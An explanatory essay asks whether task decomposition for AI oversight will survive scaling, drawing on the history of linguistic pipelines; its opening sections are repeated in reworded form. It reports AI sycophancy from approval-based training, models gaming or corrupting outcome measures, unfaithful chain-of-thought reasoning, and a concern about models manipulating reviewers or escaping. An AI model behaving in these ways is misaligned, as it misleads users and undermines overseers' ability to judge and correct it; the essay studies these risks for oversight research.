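# Whether task decomposition for AI oversight will survive scaling, judged against the history of linguistic pipelines

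## What does it mean to oversee an AI system by breaking its task into parts?

Oversight of an AI system is the ability of people, or of tools they trust, to judge what the system is doing and correct it. Some methods do this through task decomposition, which breaks a task into smaller tasks whose results combine into an answer, so that a person can check the parts even when the whole is too long or too difficult to check. For decades, engineers similarly built language software as a chain of separate stages that a linguist could inspect, but models trained as a single unit then replaced most of those chains. The same may happen to decomposition as a means of oversight.

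### One question, answered twice

Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would do them any good, and asks an AI system to review the research.

A developer could build such a system by having a language model write complete reviews and asking readers to rate them thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then adjusts the whole model to make well-liked reviews more probable. Nobody specifies how the model should search, which studies it should set aside or how it should weigh the rest. This is end-to-end training, in which the developer adjusts a whole system to improve its final output and sets no separate targets for the intermediate steps. It is also outcome supervision, because it rewards only the final result.

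The weakness is that a reader who hopes for good news about iron may prefer a review that supplies it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a real case, in which an update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. The ratings were one of several changes, so the episode does not isolate their effect, but OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened the main signal holding flattery in check.

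Outcome supervision can use better measures than approval. For example, OpenAI's deep research agent searches the web and writes cited reports. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the agent's training compared responses with known answers or, for open-ended tasks, with rubrics. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* calls this end-to-end reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and reports that the model learned to plan its own steps.

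The iron question comes from *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), a post written for the research non-profit Ought, which describes a quite different way of answering it. The system first clarifies what kind of iron and what benefit the question is about, then searches for candidate papers. It checks whether each study addresses this question in people similar to the person asking, whether it is a randomised controlled trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. It discards any study that fails one of these checks and summarises the rest. If no studies remain, it relaxes the question and searches again.

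Stuhlmüller and Byun call this "far from a great process". It would reject even a careful observational study of side effects, for example. But the person asking can look through the rejected studies and object to that exclusion, whereas a review produced in one step gives them no comparable place to object.

A system is a pipeline if the developer writes a separate component for each stage and fixes the order in which results pass from one to the next. In process supervision, people judge the model's individual steps, and training rewards or penalises the model for them. A pipeline doesn't require process supervision, because it can run on a general-purpose model that nobody trained for any of its stages. A developer can also use process supervision without a pipeline, by rewarding the steps of a single model that has no stages.

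### Readable steps and real ones

That last possibility exists because a model can write out steps that nobody built. The reasoning a model writes before its answer or action is called its chain of thought. It is usually legible, meaning that a person can readily follow it. Faithfulness is a separate property. It is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. A chain of thought can be legible without being faithful. In the iron review, for example, it might clearly state that a large trial was left out for "high risk of bias" when a hopeful phrase in the user's question had decided the matter.

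*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model may wrongly compute the third side as 16, then use 13 in the sum without noting the change, and reach the correct answer of 30. Using 16 would have given 33, so some computation missing from the text must have supplied the 13. The paper counts an explanation as faithful only if its steps bear on the conclusion, the conclusion depends on them, and no important cause is left out. It adds, less strictly, that the reasoning should be sound. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a shorter definition, that the question should influence the answer only through the written reasoning.

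Even an honest-looking step may have no effect on the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) examined a model's solution to a competition geometry problem that contained two very similar self-checks, each beginning with the thought that there might be an error. They had the model redo the rest of the solution many times from just before and just after each check, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. One check made no difference, while the other, which found a wrong sign in the position of a single point, raised the figure from about 52% to about 94%. A person reading the two checks would have had little reason to treat them differently.

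A pipeline gives some protection here that a chain of thought does not. The program can pass only the accepted studies to the summarising stage, so a rejected trial has no direct route into the summary. The protection is partial because the summarising stage is a neural network that may have learned about the rejected trial from the iron literature in its training data. Splitting the task into stages lets the program control what passes between them, but it does not make the inside of each stage any easier to inspect.

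### Three families of method

Proposals for overseeing AI by decomposing its tasks fall roughly into three groups: rewarding steps, factored cognition and scaffolded agents. They differ in who chooses the parts and in whether anyone trains on the parts or only reads them.

Rewarding steps leaves the whole task to one model and judges each step of its written solution. To argue for this, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, distinguished wrong final answers from right ones reached through at least one wrong step. In the best earlier system they cite, 14% of the right answers had a flawed derivation, and an answer key would have caught none of them. The usual tool is a process reward model, a second model that scores each step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built one from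 some 800,000 human labels, each marking one line of a mathematical solution as positive, negative or neutral. Their model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates together, so a ten-step solution with 0.95 on every line scores about 0.60. The solution's steps depend on how the model writes it, since the designer specifies little more than that each new line begins a new step. Lightman and colleagues trained only the scorer and used it to pick the best of many candidate solutions, whereas Uesato and colleagues also used such scores to train the model writing the solutions. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a trade-off between rewarding final answers and rewarding steps. A trustworthy check on the final answer is hard to cheat but doesn't indicate which step helped, while a process reward model does indicate this but, because it is learned, can be biased or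 exploited.

Factored cognition splits the work itself. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines it as breaking sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks", and calls a program that describes the split a "recipe". In the iron review, "was this trial randomised?" is a good sub-question, unlike "What should this person do?", because someone with only the methods section can answer it and someone else can check the answer in a minute. The approach depends on the hypothesis, stated in *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a course on AI safety, that people or models who never see the whole problem can solve hard problems by combining small contributions that need almost no context. A designer can write the recipe in advance, or the system can devise it as it goes, since, as Ought remarks, "Task decomposition is another subtask, after all." Ought intended developers to train models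 on the parts by collecting human demonstrations and feedback for each kind of sub-question, but a developer can also put the sub-questions to an off-the-shelf model and read the answers.

Scaffolded agents are the family most people now encounter in products. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the program around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and a division of work. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which code written beforehand fixes the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. An iron review could be run as either, with the designer choosing the parts in a workflow and the model choosing them in an agent. The distinction has since become harder to draw. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes a feature of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that lets the model write a program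 to divide the task among copies of itself. It also describes a research command that runs parallel searches, fetches sources, has separate agents challenge the claims found in them and then writes a cited report. These steps are fairly close to Stuhlmüller and Byun's list.

In this family, people and programs mostly read the parts rather than train on them. Reading can still involve considerable control. If an agent acts only by typing commands into a general-purpose terminal, the scaffold receives an undifferentiated string of text each time. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) recommends giving certain actions, especially those that are hard to reverse, a dedicated tool with named inputs, so that the scaffold can log the action or hold it until a user confirms. A developer may also train the model inside the scaffold on whether the whole job succeeded, which is outcome supervision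 even if the log contains many intermediate steps.

### Ought's spectrum

Stuhlmüller and Byun's post for Ought explains most directly why anyone would prefer stepwise review. It arranges systems along a spectrum. At the process-based end, developers divide the task in a way that people can understand and supervise the reasoning steps directly. At the outcome-based end, they optimise the whole system at once and supervise its final results.

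A system can have named parts and still belong near the outcome end. MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi, has three networks, one of which looks like a model of how the game unfolds. Because training adjusts all three jointly for reward and mutual consistency, that network need not represent anything a person would recognise as the game. Ought's example from the process end is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no record of similar earlier telescopes to go on, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Most systems fall somewhere between. A question-answering system might have separate networks for writing search queries, extracting passages and summarising them, each trained on human examples. If the developer then tunes the queries according to how readers rate the final answers, the system moves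 some way towards the outcome end.

Ought gives two reasons for staying near the process end. One is that outcome data often do not exist. The results of thirty-year forecasts or AI policy arrive too late to train a model on, or never arrive, whereas there is plenty of feedback on what keeps people watching videos. Training only on outcomes will therefore produce systems that are good at keeping people watching but poor at long-term forecasting and policy. Breaking long tasks into short ones that people can judge today would correct this imbalance.

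The other reason is that a system cannot game an outcome measure if there isn't one. Developers cannot write down everything they care about, so they reward a proxy, which does not fully separate good results from results that seem good. The more capable the system, the harder it optimizes that proxy, and Ought expects that a system will eventually corrupt the measurement if that is easier than doing the work. Developers may avoid this failure if people understand each component's role and have good arguments that the component will fill it.

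The argument about missing data seems to me the sturdier of the two, since a person's verdict on a step is also a measurement.

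## What does it mean to oversee an AI system by breaking its task into parts?

Oversight of an AI system is the ability of people, or tools they trust, to judge what the system is doing and correct it. Some oversight methods use task decomposition, which breaks a task into smaller tasks whose results combine into an answer, so that a person can check the parts even when the whole is too long or difficult to check. Engineers similarly built language software for decades as a chain of separate stages that a linguist could inspect, but models trained as a single unit then replaced most of those chains. Whether decomposition for oversight will also be replaced depends in part on how the term is defined.

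### One question, answered twice

Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would do them any good, and asks an AI system to review the research.

A developer could build such a system by having a language model write complete reviews, which readers rate thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then makes well-liked reviews more probable. Nobody specifies how the model should search, which studies it should set aside or how it should weigh the rest. This is end-to-end training, in which the developer adjusts the whole system at once to improve its final output, with no separate targets for the steps in between. It is also outcome supervision, meaning training that rewards only the final result.

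The weakness is that a reader who hopes for good news about iron may prefer a review that supplies it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. The ratings were one change among several, so the episode does not isolate their effect, but OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened the main signal holding flattery in check.

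Outcome supervision can use better measures than approval. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI trained deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes cited reports, by comparing its responses with known answers or, for open-ended tasks, with rubrics. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* calls this end-to-end reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and reports that the model learned to plan its own steps.

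The iron question comes from *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a post that Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote for the research non-profit Ought (2022), which describes a different way to answer it. The system first clarifies what kind of iron and what benefit the question is about, then searches for candidate papers. It checks whether each study addresses the question in people similar to the person asking, is a randomised controlled trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. It discards any study that fails one of these checks and summarises the rest. If no studies are left, it relaxes the question and searches again.

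Stuhlmüller and Byun call this "far from a great process". It would reject even a careful observational study of side effects. But the person asking can look through the rejected studies and object to that exclusion. They would have no comparable chance to object if they received only a finished review.

A pipeline is a system in which the developer writes a separate component for each stage and fixes the order in which results pass between them. In process supervision, people judge a model's individual steps, and training rewards or penalises the model for them. A developer can use either without the other. A pipeline can run on a general-purpose model that nobody trained for any of its stages, and a developer can reward the steps of a single model that has no separate stages.

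### Readable steps and real ones

A model can write out steps that nobody designed in advance. The reasoning text it writes before its answer or action is called its chain of thought. This text usually has high legibility, meaning that a person can easily follow it. Faithfulness is a separate property, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. In the iron review, for example, the chain of thought would be legible but unfaithful if it gave "high risk of bias" as the reason for leaving out a large trial when a hopeful phrase in the user's question had tipped the balance.

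In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model may wrongly compute the third side as 16, then use 13 in the sum without noting the change, and arrive at the correct 30. Adding the 16 it had written down would have given 33, so the 13 must have come from some computation that the text leaves out. They count an explanation as faithful only if its steps bear on the conclusion, the conclusion depends on those steps, and no important cause is left out. They add, less strictly, that the reasoning should be sound. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) states the requirement more compactly, saying that the question should influence the answer only through the written reasoning.

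Even a reasoning step that looks honest may have no effect on the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) examined a model's solution to a competition geometry problem that contained two very similar self-checks, each raising the possibility of an error. They had the model redo the rest of the solution many times, starting just before and just after each check, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. One check made no difference to that rate, while the other, which uncovered a wrong sign in the position of one point, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. A person reading the two checks would have had little reason to treat them differently.

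A pipeline gives some protection here that a chain of thought does not. The program can pass only the accepted studies to the summarising stage, so a rejected trial has no direct route into the summary. The protection is partial because the summarising stage is itself a neural network and may have been trained on much of the iron literature, including the rejected trials. Using separate stages controls what passes between them but does not make the inside of each stage easier to inspect.

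### Three families of method

Proposals for overseeing AI through decomposition fall roughly into three groups: rewarding steps, factored cognition and scaffolded agents. They differ in who chooses the parts and in whether anyone trains on the parts or only reads them.

Rewarding steps means having one model write the whole solution and judging each step of it. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the case for checking steps by distinguishing wrong final answers from right final answers reached through at least one wrong step. In the best earlier system they cite, 14% of the right answers had a flawed derivation, which checking only the final answers would have missed. The usual tool is a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a written solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023),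 in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built one from some 800,000 human labels, each marking one step of a mathematical solution as positive, negative or neutral. Their model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates, so a ten-step solution with 0.95 for every step scores about 0.60.

In this family, the model that writes the solution chooses the parts, and the designer decides little beyond the rule that a new line begins a new step. The parts are used for training, but which models are trained varies. Lightman and colleagues trained only the scorer on them and used it to pick the best of many candidate solutions, whereas Uesato and colleagues also used such scores to train the model that writes the solutions. Rewarding steps also has a drawback. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that a process reward model can indicate which step helped but, because it is learned,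 can be biased or exploited, whereas a trustworthy check on the final answer is hard to cheat but gives no such indication.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines factored cognition as breaking sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks", and calls a program that describes the split a "recipe". In the iron review, "was this trial randomised?" is a good sub-question, unlike "what should this person do?", because one person can answer it from the methods section alone and another can check the answer in a minute. The approach depends on a hypothesis stated in *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a course on AI safety: people or models who never see the whole problem can solve hard problems by combining small contributions that need almost no context. A designer can write the recipe in advance, or the system can devise it as it goes, since, as Ought remarks, "Task decomposition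 is another subtask, after all." Ought meant developers to train on the parts, collecting human demonstrations and feedback for each kind of sub-question, but a developer can also put the sub-questions to an off-the-shelf model and read its answers.

Scaffolded agents are the family most people now encounter in products. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the program around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and a division of work. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which code written beforehand determines the steps, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. An iron review could run as a workflow, with the designer choosing the parts, or as an agent, with the model choosing them. The two have since become harder to distinguish. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes a feature of Claude Code, the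 company's coding agent, that lets the model write its own program for dividing a task among subordinate agents. It also describes a research command that runs parallel searches, fetches sources, tries to refute their claims and then writes a cited report. These steps are fairly close to Stuhlmüller and Byun's list.

People and programs mostly read the parts of a scaffolded agent's work rather than train on them, but reading can still involve a good deal of control. If an agent acts only by typing commands into a general-purpose terminal, the scaffold receives an undifferentiated string of text each time. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) recommends giving certain actions, such as those that are hard to reverse, a dedicated tool with named inputs. The scaffold can then log these actions or hold them until a user confirms. A developer may also train the model inside the scaffold on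 whether the whole job succeeded, which is outcome supervision even if the log shows many intermediate steps.

### Ought's spectrum

In their post for Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun explain directly why anyone would prefer stepwise review. They place systems on a spectrum from process-based systems, which are built on decompositions that people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps, to outcome-based systems, which are built on end-to-end optimisation, with supervision of final results.

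A system can have named parts and still be trained mainly on outcomes. MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi, has three networks, one of which looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But training adjusts all three jointly for reward and mutual consistency, so that network need not represent anything a person would recognise as the game. Ought's example of a process-based system is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Most systems fall between these two. A question-answering system might have separate networks for writing search queries, extracting passages and summarising them, each trained on human examples. If the developer then tunes the queries according to how readers rate the final answers, the system becomes somewhat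 more outcome-based.

Ought gives two reasons for staying near the process end. One is that outcome data often do not exist. Developers cannot readily train a model on the results of thirty-year forecasts or of AI policy, because those results arrive too late or never, but they have plenty of feedback on what keeps people watching videos. If they can train only on outcomes, they will therefore build systems that hold attention well and forecast badly. Breaking long tasks into short ones that people can judge today would help correct this imbalance.

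The other reason is that a system cannot game an outcome measure if there isn't one. Developers cannot write down everything they care about, so they reward a proxy, which does not fully separate good results from results that only seem good. More capable systems optimize the proxy harder, and Ought expects that one will eventually corrupt the measurement if that is easier than doing the work. Developers may avoid this failure if people understand each component's role and there are good arguments that the component will fill it.

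The argument about missing data is the stronger of the two, since a person's verdict on a step is also a measurement. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes expects that training a model to win approval for its proposed steps will gradually turn its explanations into manipulation wherever reviewers cannot check for themselves, though Byrnes considers this much less bad than a model manipulating its reviewers into helping it escape. Byrnes also distinguishes two ideas called process-based supervision, which let an overseer see very different amounts of the work. Ought's version appears to rely on keeping the opaque computation within each step small. A version from Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, would allow five hours of unobserved reasoning before a step, provided that training never rewards the model for the real-world consequences of its actions.

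Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledged that computer vision and language processing had started with more structured systems and moved to end-to-end ones. In those fields, they wrote, structured systems were "much worse", and nobody knew how to make them competitive on standard benchmarks. They called this a bitter lesson, Richard Sutton's 2019 phrase for the tendency of general methods that exploit computation to beat built-in human knowledge. In April 2022 they still thought it was unclear which tasks would end up with structured systems and which with end-to-end ones, and they argued that either end of this spectrum might become self-reinforcing.

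### Four meanings of survival

A method could survive scaling (the growth of models in size, data and computing power) in one sense but not in another. At least four senses matter, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

A method is competitive on performance if a system that uses it does the task about as well as one that does not, using similar resources. The structured vision and language systems did not remain competitive in this sense.

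Task decomposition is used in training if developers still reward or correct the parts. A process reward model can meet this standard without appearing in the finished product, because it may be used only during training.

Decomposition is present in deployed systems if products still run in parts when people use them. The iron review might still be split into stages by a workflow around a model whose developer had rewarded only finished reports. Such stages may serve purposes other than inspection. Anthropic, for example, recommends dividing long jobs among agents to improve performance, because a model working alone tends to stop early, favour its own findings or lose track of the goal.

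Finally, a method is still informative if reading the parts helps an overseer predict what the system will do or catch what it has done wrong. The triangle with the vanishing 16 shows how a method could pass the performance test and fail this one. A method could also be informative after it has fallen behind on performance. For example, a clinic might keep running a slow, stepwise iron review beside a stronger model, and have a doctor look closely wherever the two disagree.

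## Why were linguistic pipelines replaced by end-to-end training?

End-to-end training replaced linguistic pipelines because it performed better. In 2008 the best systems for working out who did what to whom in a sentence relied on a separate grammatical parser. By 2017 neural networks without a parser scored about five points higher on the same test, and similar networks had overtaken older systems in translation and in tracking which words refer to the same thing. People could read the pipelines' intermediate outputs, but that did not keep the pipelines competitive.

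### One sentence through the stages

*The Importance of Syntactic Parsing and Inference in Semantic Role Labeling* (Punyakanok, Roth and Yih, 2008) uses the example "I left my pearls to my daughter-in-law in my will". A classical pipeline would pass this sentence through at least four programs, each trained on text that annotators had labelled for that stage.

The part-of-speech tagger gives every word a grammatical category. It has to mark "left" as a past-tense verb, although it is an adjective in "my left hand", and "will" as a noun, although it is more often an auxiliary verb. The usual training data came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles in which annotators had marked each word's category and each sentence's grammatical structure. A standard version of the task has 45 tags and about 912,000 words of training text.

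Next, the parser groups the words into nested phrases. It should make "my pearls" a noun phrase and place it, together with "to my daughter-in-law", under the verb "left". It must also attach "in my will" either to "left", which would mean the speaker made the bequest in the will, or to "daughter-in-law", which would mean the daughter-in-law is in the will. Parsers learned to make such choices from the Treebank's hand-drawn trees.

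Semantic role labelling then identifies the part each phrase plays in the event. The correct output marks "I" as the leaver, "my pearls" as the thing left, "to my daughter-in-law" as the beneficiary and "in my will" as the location. The training data came from PropBank, whose annotators added role labels to the phrases in the Treebank's trees, so this stage depended on two layers of human annotation. The usual training portion contains about 332,000 labelled phrases.

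Finally, coreference resolution groups the expressions that refer to the same thing. "I" and the three uses of "my" all refer to one person. If the next sentence were "She sold them", this stage should link "she" to the daughter-in-law and "them" to the pearls. A standard English training set has 2,802 documents in which annotators marked these groups.

An engineer could read the output of any stage. If the system wrongly concluded that the daughter-in-law had left the pearls to someone, the engineer could check the tags, then the tree, then the roles, correct the first error, and run the later stages on the corrected version.

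### Role labelling without a parser

Researchers long thought that role labelling needed a parser, and Punyakanok and colleagues measured how much a parser helped. Their role labeller had four steps of its own. The first started at the verb and climbed the parse tree, collecting neighbouring phrases as candidates. One classifier then removed candidates that played no role, and another assigned roles to the rest. The last step chose the combination of labels with the highest total score among those that satisfied a list of rules, such as the rule that a verb like "leave" has at most one leaver.

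They compared this system with one that had only tags, short unnested phrases and clause boundaries. On newspaper text, the system with the full parser had an F1 score of 76.3, and the one without it scored 71.1. F1 combines precision (the share of the system's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct labels it finds). Almost all of the benefit came from collecting candidates. When the researchers supplied the correct phrase boundaries, the two systems scored within 0.3 points of each other.

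In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011) tried to do without most of this linguistic knowledge. They built one general neural network design for tagging, phrase-finding, name recognition and role labelling. Before training it on labelled examples, they trained a network to learn numerical representations of words from about 852 million words of unlabelled text. The results nearly matched established systems on the simpler tasks. In tagging, for example, the network got 97.20% of tags correct, compared with 97.24% for the established system. On role labelling, though, it scored 74.2 without parse trees and 76.1 with them, while the best pipeline scored 77.9.

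In 2011, the pipeline was still ahead on the hardest of the four tasks. But training on unlabelled text had by itself raised the network's score from 71.0 to 74.2, and a larger round of this training had helped more than a smaller one. The work also depended on recent hardware. Collobert and colleagues spent about seven weeks training their language model, and wrote that if they had started ten years earlier on a computer of the time, "training would only be nearing completion today".

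Zhou and Xu overtook the parser-based systems in 2015 with a deeper network. *Deep Semantic Role Labeling* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2017) extended the lead with an eight-layer network that read the sentence in both directions. The results below all come from a 2005 competition's test set, which mixes newspaper text with other kinds of writing.

| System | Parse trees per sentence | F1 |
|---|---|---|
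| Punyakanok and colleagues, competition entry | 6 | 77.9 |
| Collobert and colleagues | 0 | 74.2 |
| Collobert and colleagues, with a parser | 1 | 76.1 |
| Zhou and Xu | 0 | 81.1 |
| He and colleagues, one network | 0 | 81.6 |
| He and colleagues, five networks combined | 0 | 83.2 |

He and colleagues found that the network assigned the wrong role about as often as the older systems but missed far fewer phrases. They suggest that parser errors had made some phrases hard for the older systems to recover. The network's accuracy also fell less when a phrase was far from its verb, where a parse tree ought to be most useful.

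The network still needed a hand-written rule. It tags each word as beginning a role, continuing one or standing outside all of them, and it sometimes produced impossible sequences, such as a beneficiary that continues without having begun. A simple rule against these sequences raised the score on development data from 81.5 to 82.7. A second rule, which forbade a verb from having the same core role twice, added almost nothing. Punyakanok and colleagues had treated that rule as firm, but the human annotators had sometimes broken it.

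### Translation and coreference

Machine translation moved to end-to-end training at about the same time, though its older systems were not linguists' pipelines. Phrase-based translation used statistical components, which engineers had built separately, to match short sequences of words with likely translations and assemble the results. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, replaced these components with one network trained on pairs of sentences.

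People fluent in both languages rated translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). From English to Spanish, the average rose from 4.89 for Google's phrase-based system to 5.43 for its neural one, while human translations scored 5.50. From English to Chinese, it rose from 4.04 to 4.59, against 4.99 for human translations. Google described this as reducing errors by about 60%, meaning that the neural system closed about 60% or more of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators. The test used 500 isolated, fairly simple sentences for each language pair, so it doesn't measure how well the system translated long documents.

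Coreference resolution followed in 2017. Earlier systems used a parser and hand-written rules to find expressions that might refer to something, then grouped those that referred to the same thing. *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2017) trained a single network to do both jobs. In principle, the network considers every continuous stretch of words in a document. A document of 454 words, the average in the training data, has 454 × 455 / 2 = 103,285 of them, so the system ignores stretches longer than ten words and keeps only the most promising of the rest.

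For each pair of text stretches, the network adds three numbers: how much the first looks like a referring expression, how much the second does, and how well the two match. It links each stretch to the earlier one with the highest total, or to nothing if every total is negative. Annotators supplied only the final groups of linked stretches, and training adjusted all three numbers together to reproduce those groups. The network scored 67.2, compared with 65.7 for the best earlier system, and five networks combined scored 68.8.

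Lee and colleagues' network remained partly readable. When it missed a link between two expressions, they could see whether it had failed to detect one of the expressions or had scored the pair as a poor match. The scoring formula had a separate part for each of these tasks, but the parts were no longer trained towards separate targets.

### Errors that compound

Suppose a pipeline has five stages and each is right 95% of the time. If errors at different stages are independent and any error spoils the answer, the chance of a correct answer is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The pipeline fails almost one time in four, even though each stage seems accurate on its own. Errors can compound in the same way in other chains of components, such as those in speech translation and self-driving cars.

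Real pipelines can do better or worse than this. A wrong tag does no harm if no later stage uses it, and errors at several stages may fall on the same difficult sentence, which leaves more of the other sentences free of errors. But a stage that is right 95% of the time on correct input may do much worse on a faulty parse. When Punyakanok and colleagues replaced hand-made parses with automatic ones, their role-labelling system's score fell from 86.8 to 76.3.

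Even 95% accuracy is generous for whole sentences. *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling* (Strubell, Verga and colleagues, 2018) tested a leading parser that attached and labelled about 94% of words correctly in newspaper text, but parsed only about 38% of sentences completely correctly.

The system built by He and colleagues had the same problem in the one early stage it kept, finding the verbs whose roles the network had to label. In the results above, the test supplied these verbs. When the system had to find the target words itself, the combined networks' score fell by 1.2 to 3.5 points on the various parts of the 2005 data. The score fell by 5 to 6 points on a newer dataset, where the target words also included some nouns and the system made more mistakes in finding them.

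### Information lost between stages

A pipeline stage usually passes on its conclusion without the evidence or the alternatives. If a parser finds two places to attach "in my will" and scores the wrong one slightly higher, the role labeller receives only the wrong tree and cannot use the meaning of the sentence to correct the attachment.

This loss was easy to measure where a stage discarded candidates. With automatic parses, Punyakanok and colleagues' first step kept only 86% of the phrases that had a role, so the later steps could not label the other 14%. Adding the candidates from a second parser raised the figure to 91%. This is largely why their competition entry used six parses of each sentence and reconciled the answers at the end, which worked but required running most of the pipeline six times.

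Coreference pipelines also lost information during training. According to Lee and colleagues, the best earlier system discarded more than 9% of the labelled expressions in its training data because its first stage had not found them. Their own network discarded less than 2%, all longer than ten words. Most of its improvement came from finding links that earlier systems had missed.

### Labels that only experts could supply

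Every stage needed its own annotated text, and each new language needed new annotations for every stage. Hand-written rules did not transfer easily either. *Neural Coreference Resolution with Deep Biaffine Attention by Joint Mention Detection* (2018) says that coreference pipelines were difficult to extend to new languages partly because they depended on parsers and hand-made features.

Raw text was far more plentiful than annotated text. Collobert and colleagues' unlabelled collection was more than 900 times the size of the training set for tagging. The advantage was even greater for translation, because people had already translated millions of sentences for their own purposes, and these could be used for training without annotation by linguists. The public English–French training set contained 36 million sentence pairs, and Google's internal collections were 100 to 1,000 times larger.

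Role labelling and coreference are weaker evidence on this point. The networks of 2017 no longer needed parse trees, but they still learned from expert labels for the final task. Here, end-to-end training removed only the need to label the intermediate stages. It removed the need for expert labels altogether only where people already produced the final output in large quantities. Ought pointed out that this is not true of long-term forecasts or policy.

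### Stages that aim at the wrong target

Engineers improved each stage according to its own score, but a better score did not always improve the whole system. Punyakanok and colleagues replaced the step that climbed the parse tree with two classifiers that predicted where a phrase with a semantic role might begin and end. On its own, the new step had a higher F1 than the old one (39.2 versus 36.0) and kept more of the correct phrases (95% versus 86%). Yet the complete system scored 71.1 with the new step and 76.3 with the old one.

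The researchers examined the candidates and found that the classifiers had removed the easy cases, leaving groups of overlapping phrases that differed by only a word or two. The next step could not tell these phrases apart. The tree-climbing method never produced overlapping candidates. It made more mistakes, but they were easier for the rest of the system to handle, which neither precision nor recall measured.

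End-to-end training avoids this problem because it adjusts every part according to the final score. But the final score may also be the wrong target. Google tried tuning its English–French system on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference. The BLEU score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, while the average rating from human judges went from 4.46 to 4.44. The experiment might have missed a slight improvement because it used only 500 sentences and the change in BLEU was small, but Wu and colleagues had enough doubts to leave this tuning out of their tests on production data.

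### Where syntax still helped

Parse trees could still help. He et al. penalised their network for choosing phrases that did not match a supplied tree. With human-made trees, the score on development data rose from 82.7 to 85.0. With trees from a leading parser, it rose only to 83.2, and an older parser lowered the score if the system relied on it too heavily. The network had not learned everything that correct trees could provide, but the parsers of the time were not accurate enough to supply much of what was missing.

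Strubell and colleagues found a better way to use a parser. Their network used attention, which lets each word's representation draw on other words in the sentence. They trained one part of it to link each word to its grammatical parent. Because later layers used these links, the researchers could replace them with the output of a separate parser without retraining.

The network scored 83.6 on newspaper text using its own parses, no better than the 83.7 of a version without syntax. Parses from the stronger external parser raised the score to 85.0. The gain was larger on text unlike the training data, where the score rose from 71.5 to 74.7. Syntax could therefore still put a system ahead three years after parser-free networks had taken the lead.

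The gain from external parses shrank when the network started from ELMo, word representations taken from a language model trained on a large amount of text. The parses added 0.8 points on newspaper text instead of 1.3, and 1.9 points on unfamiliar text instead of 3.2. On development data from a second, more varied dataset, the gain almost disappeared. Strubell and colleagues concluded that ELMo already encoded much of what the parser could offer on that dataset, although perfect parses would still have added about four points.

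Later results mostly point the same way. In *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, Glavaš and Vulić (2021) found that supervised parsing helped little once a model had undergone large-scale pretraining. *End-to-end Multilingual Coreference Resolution with Mention Head Prediction* (2022) reports that adding syntactic information to a coreference network did not improve it.

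Parsing did help on some narrow tests. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) describes models that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With parsed input, one model's accuracy rose from 64.4% to 86.6% on cases such as whether "The tourists and senators admired the athletes" implies "The tourists admired the athletes". But parsing made the models worse on some cases that depended on word meanings, and the researchers did not think it worth the extra computation and annotation.

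### The pipeline inside BERT

Pretrained networks seem to have learned some of the old stages without anyone specifying them. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) examines BERT, a Google language model trained mainly to fill in missing words in 3.3 billion words of English. Its training included no tags, trees or role labels.

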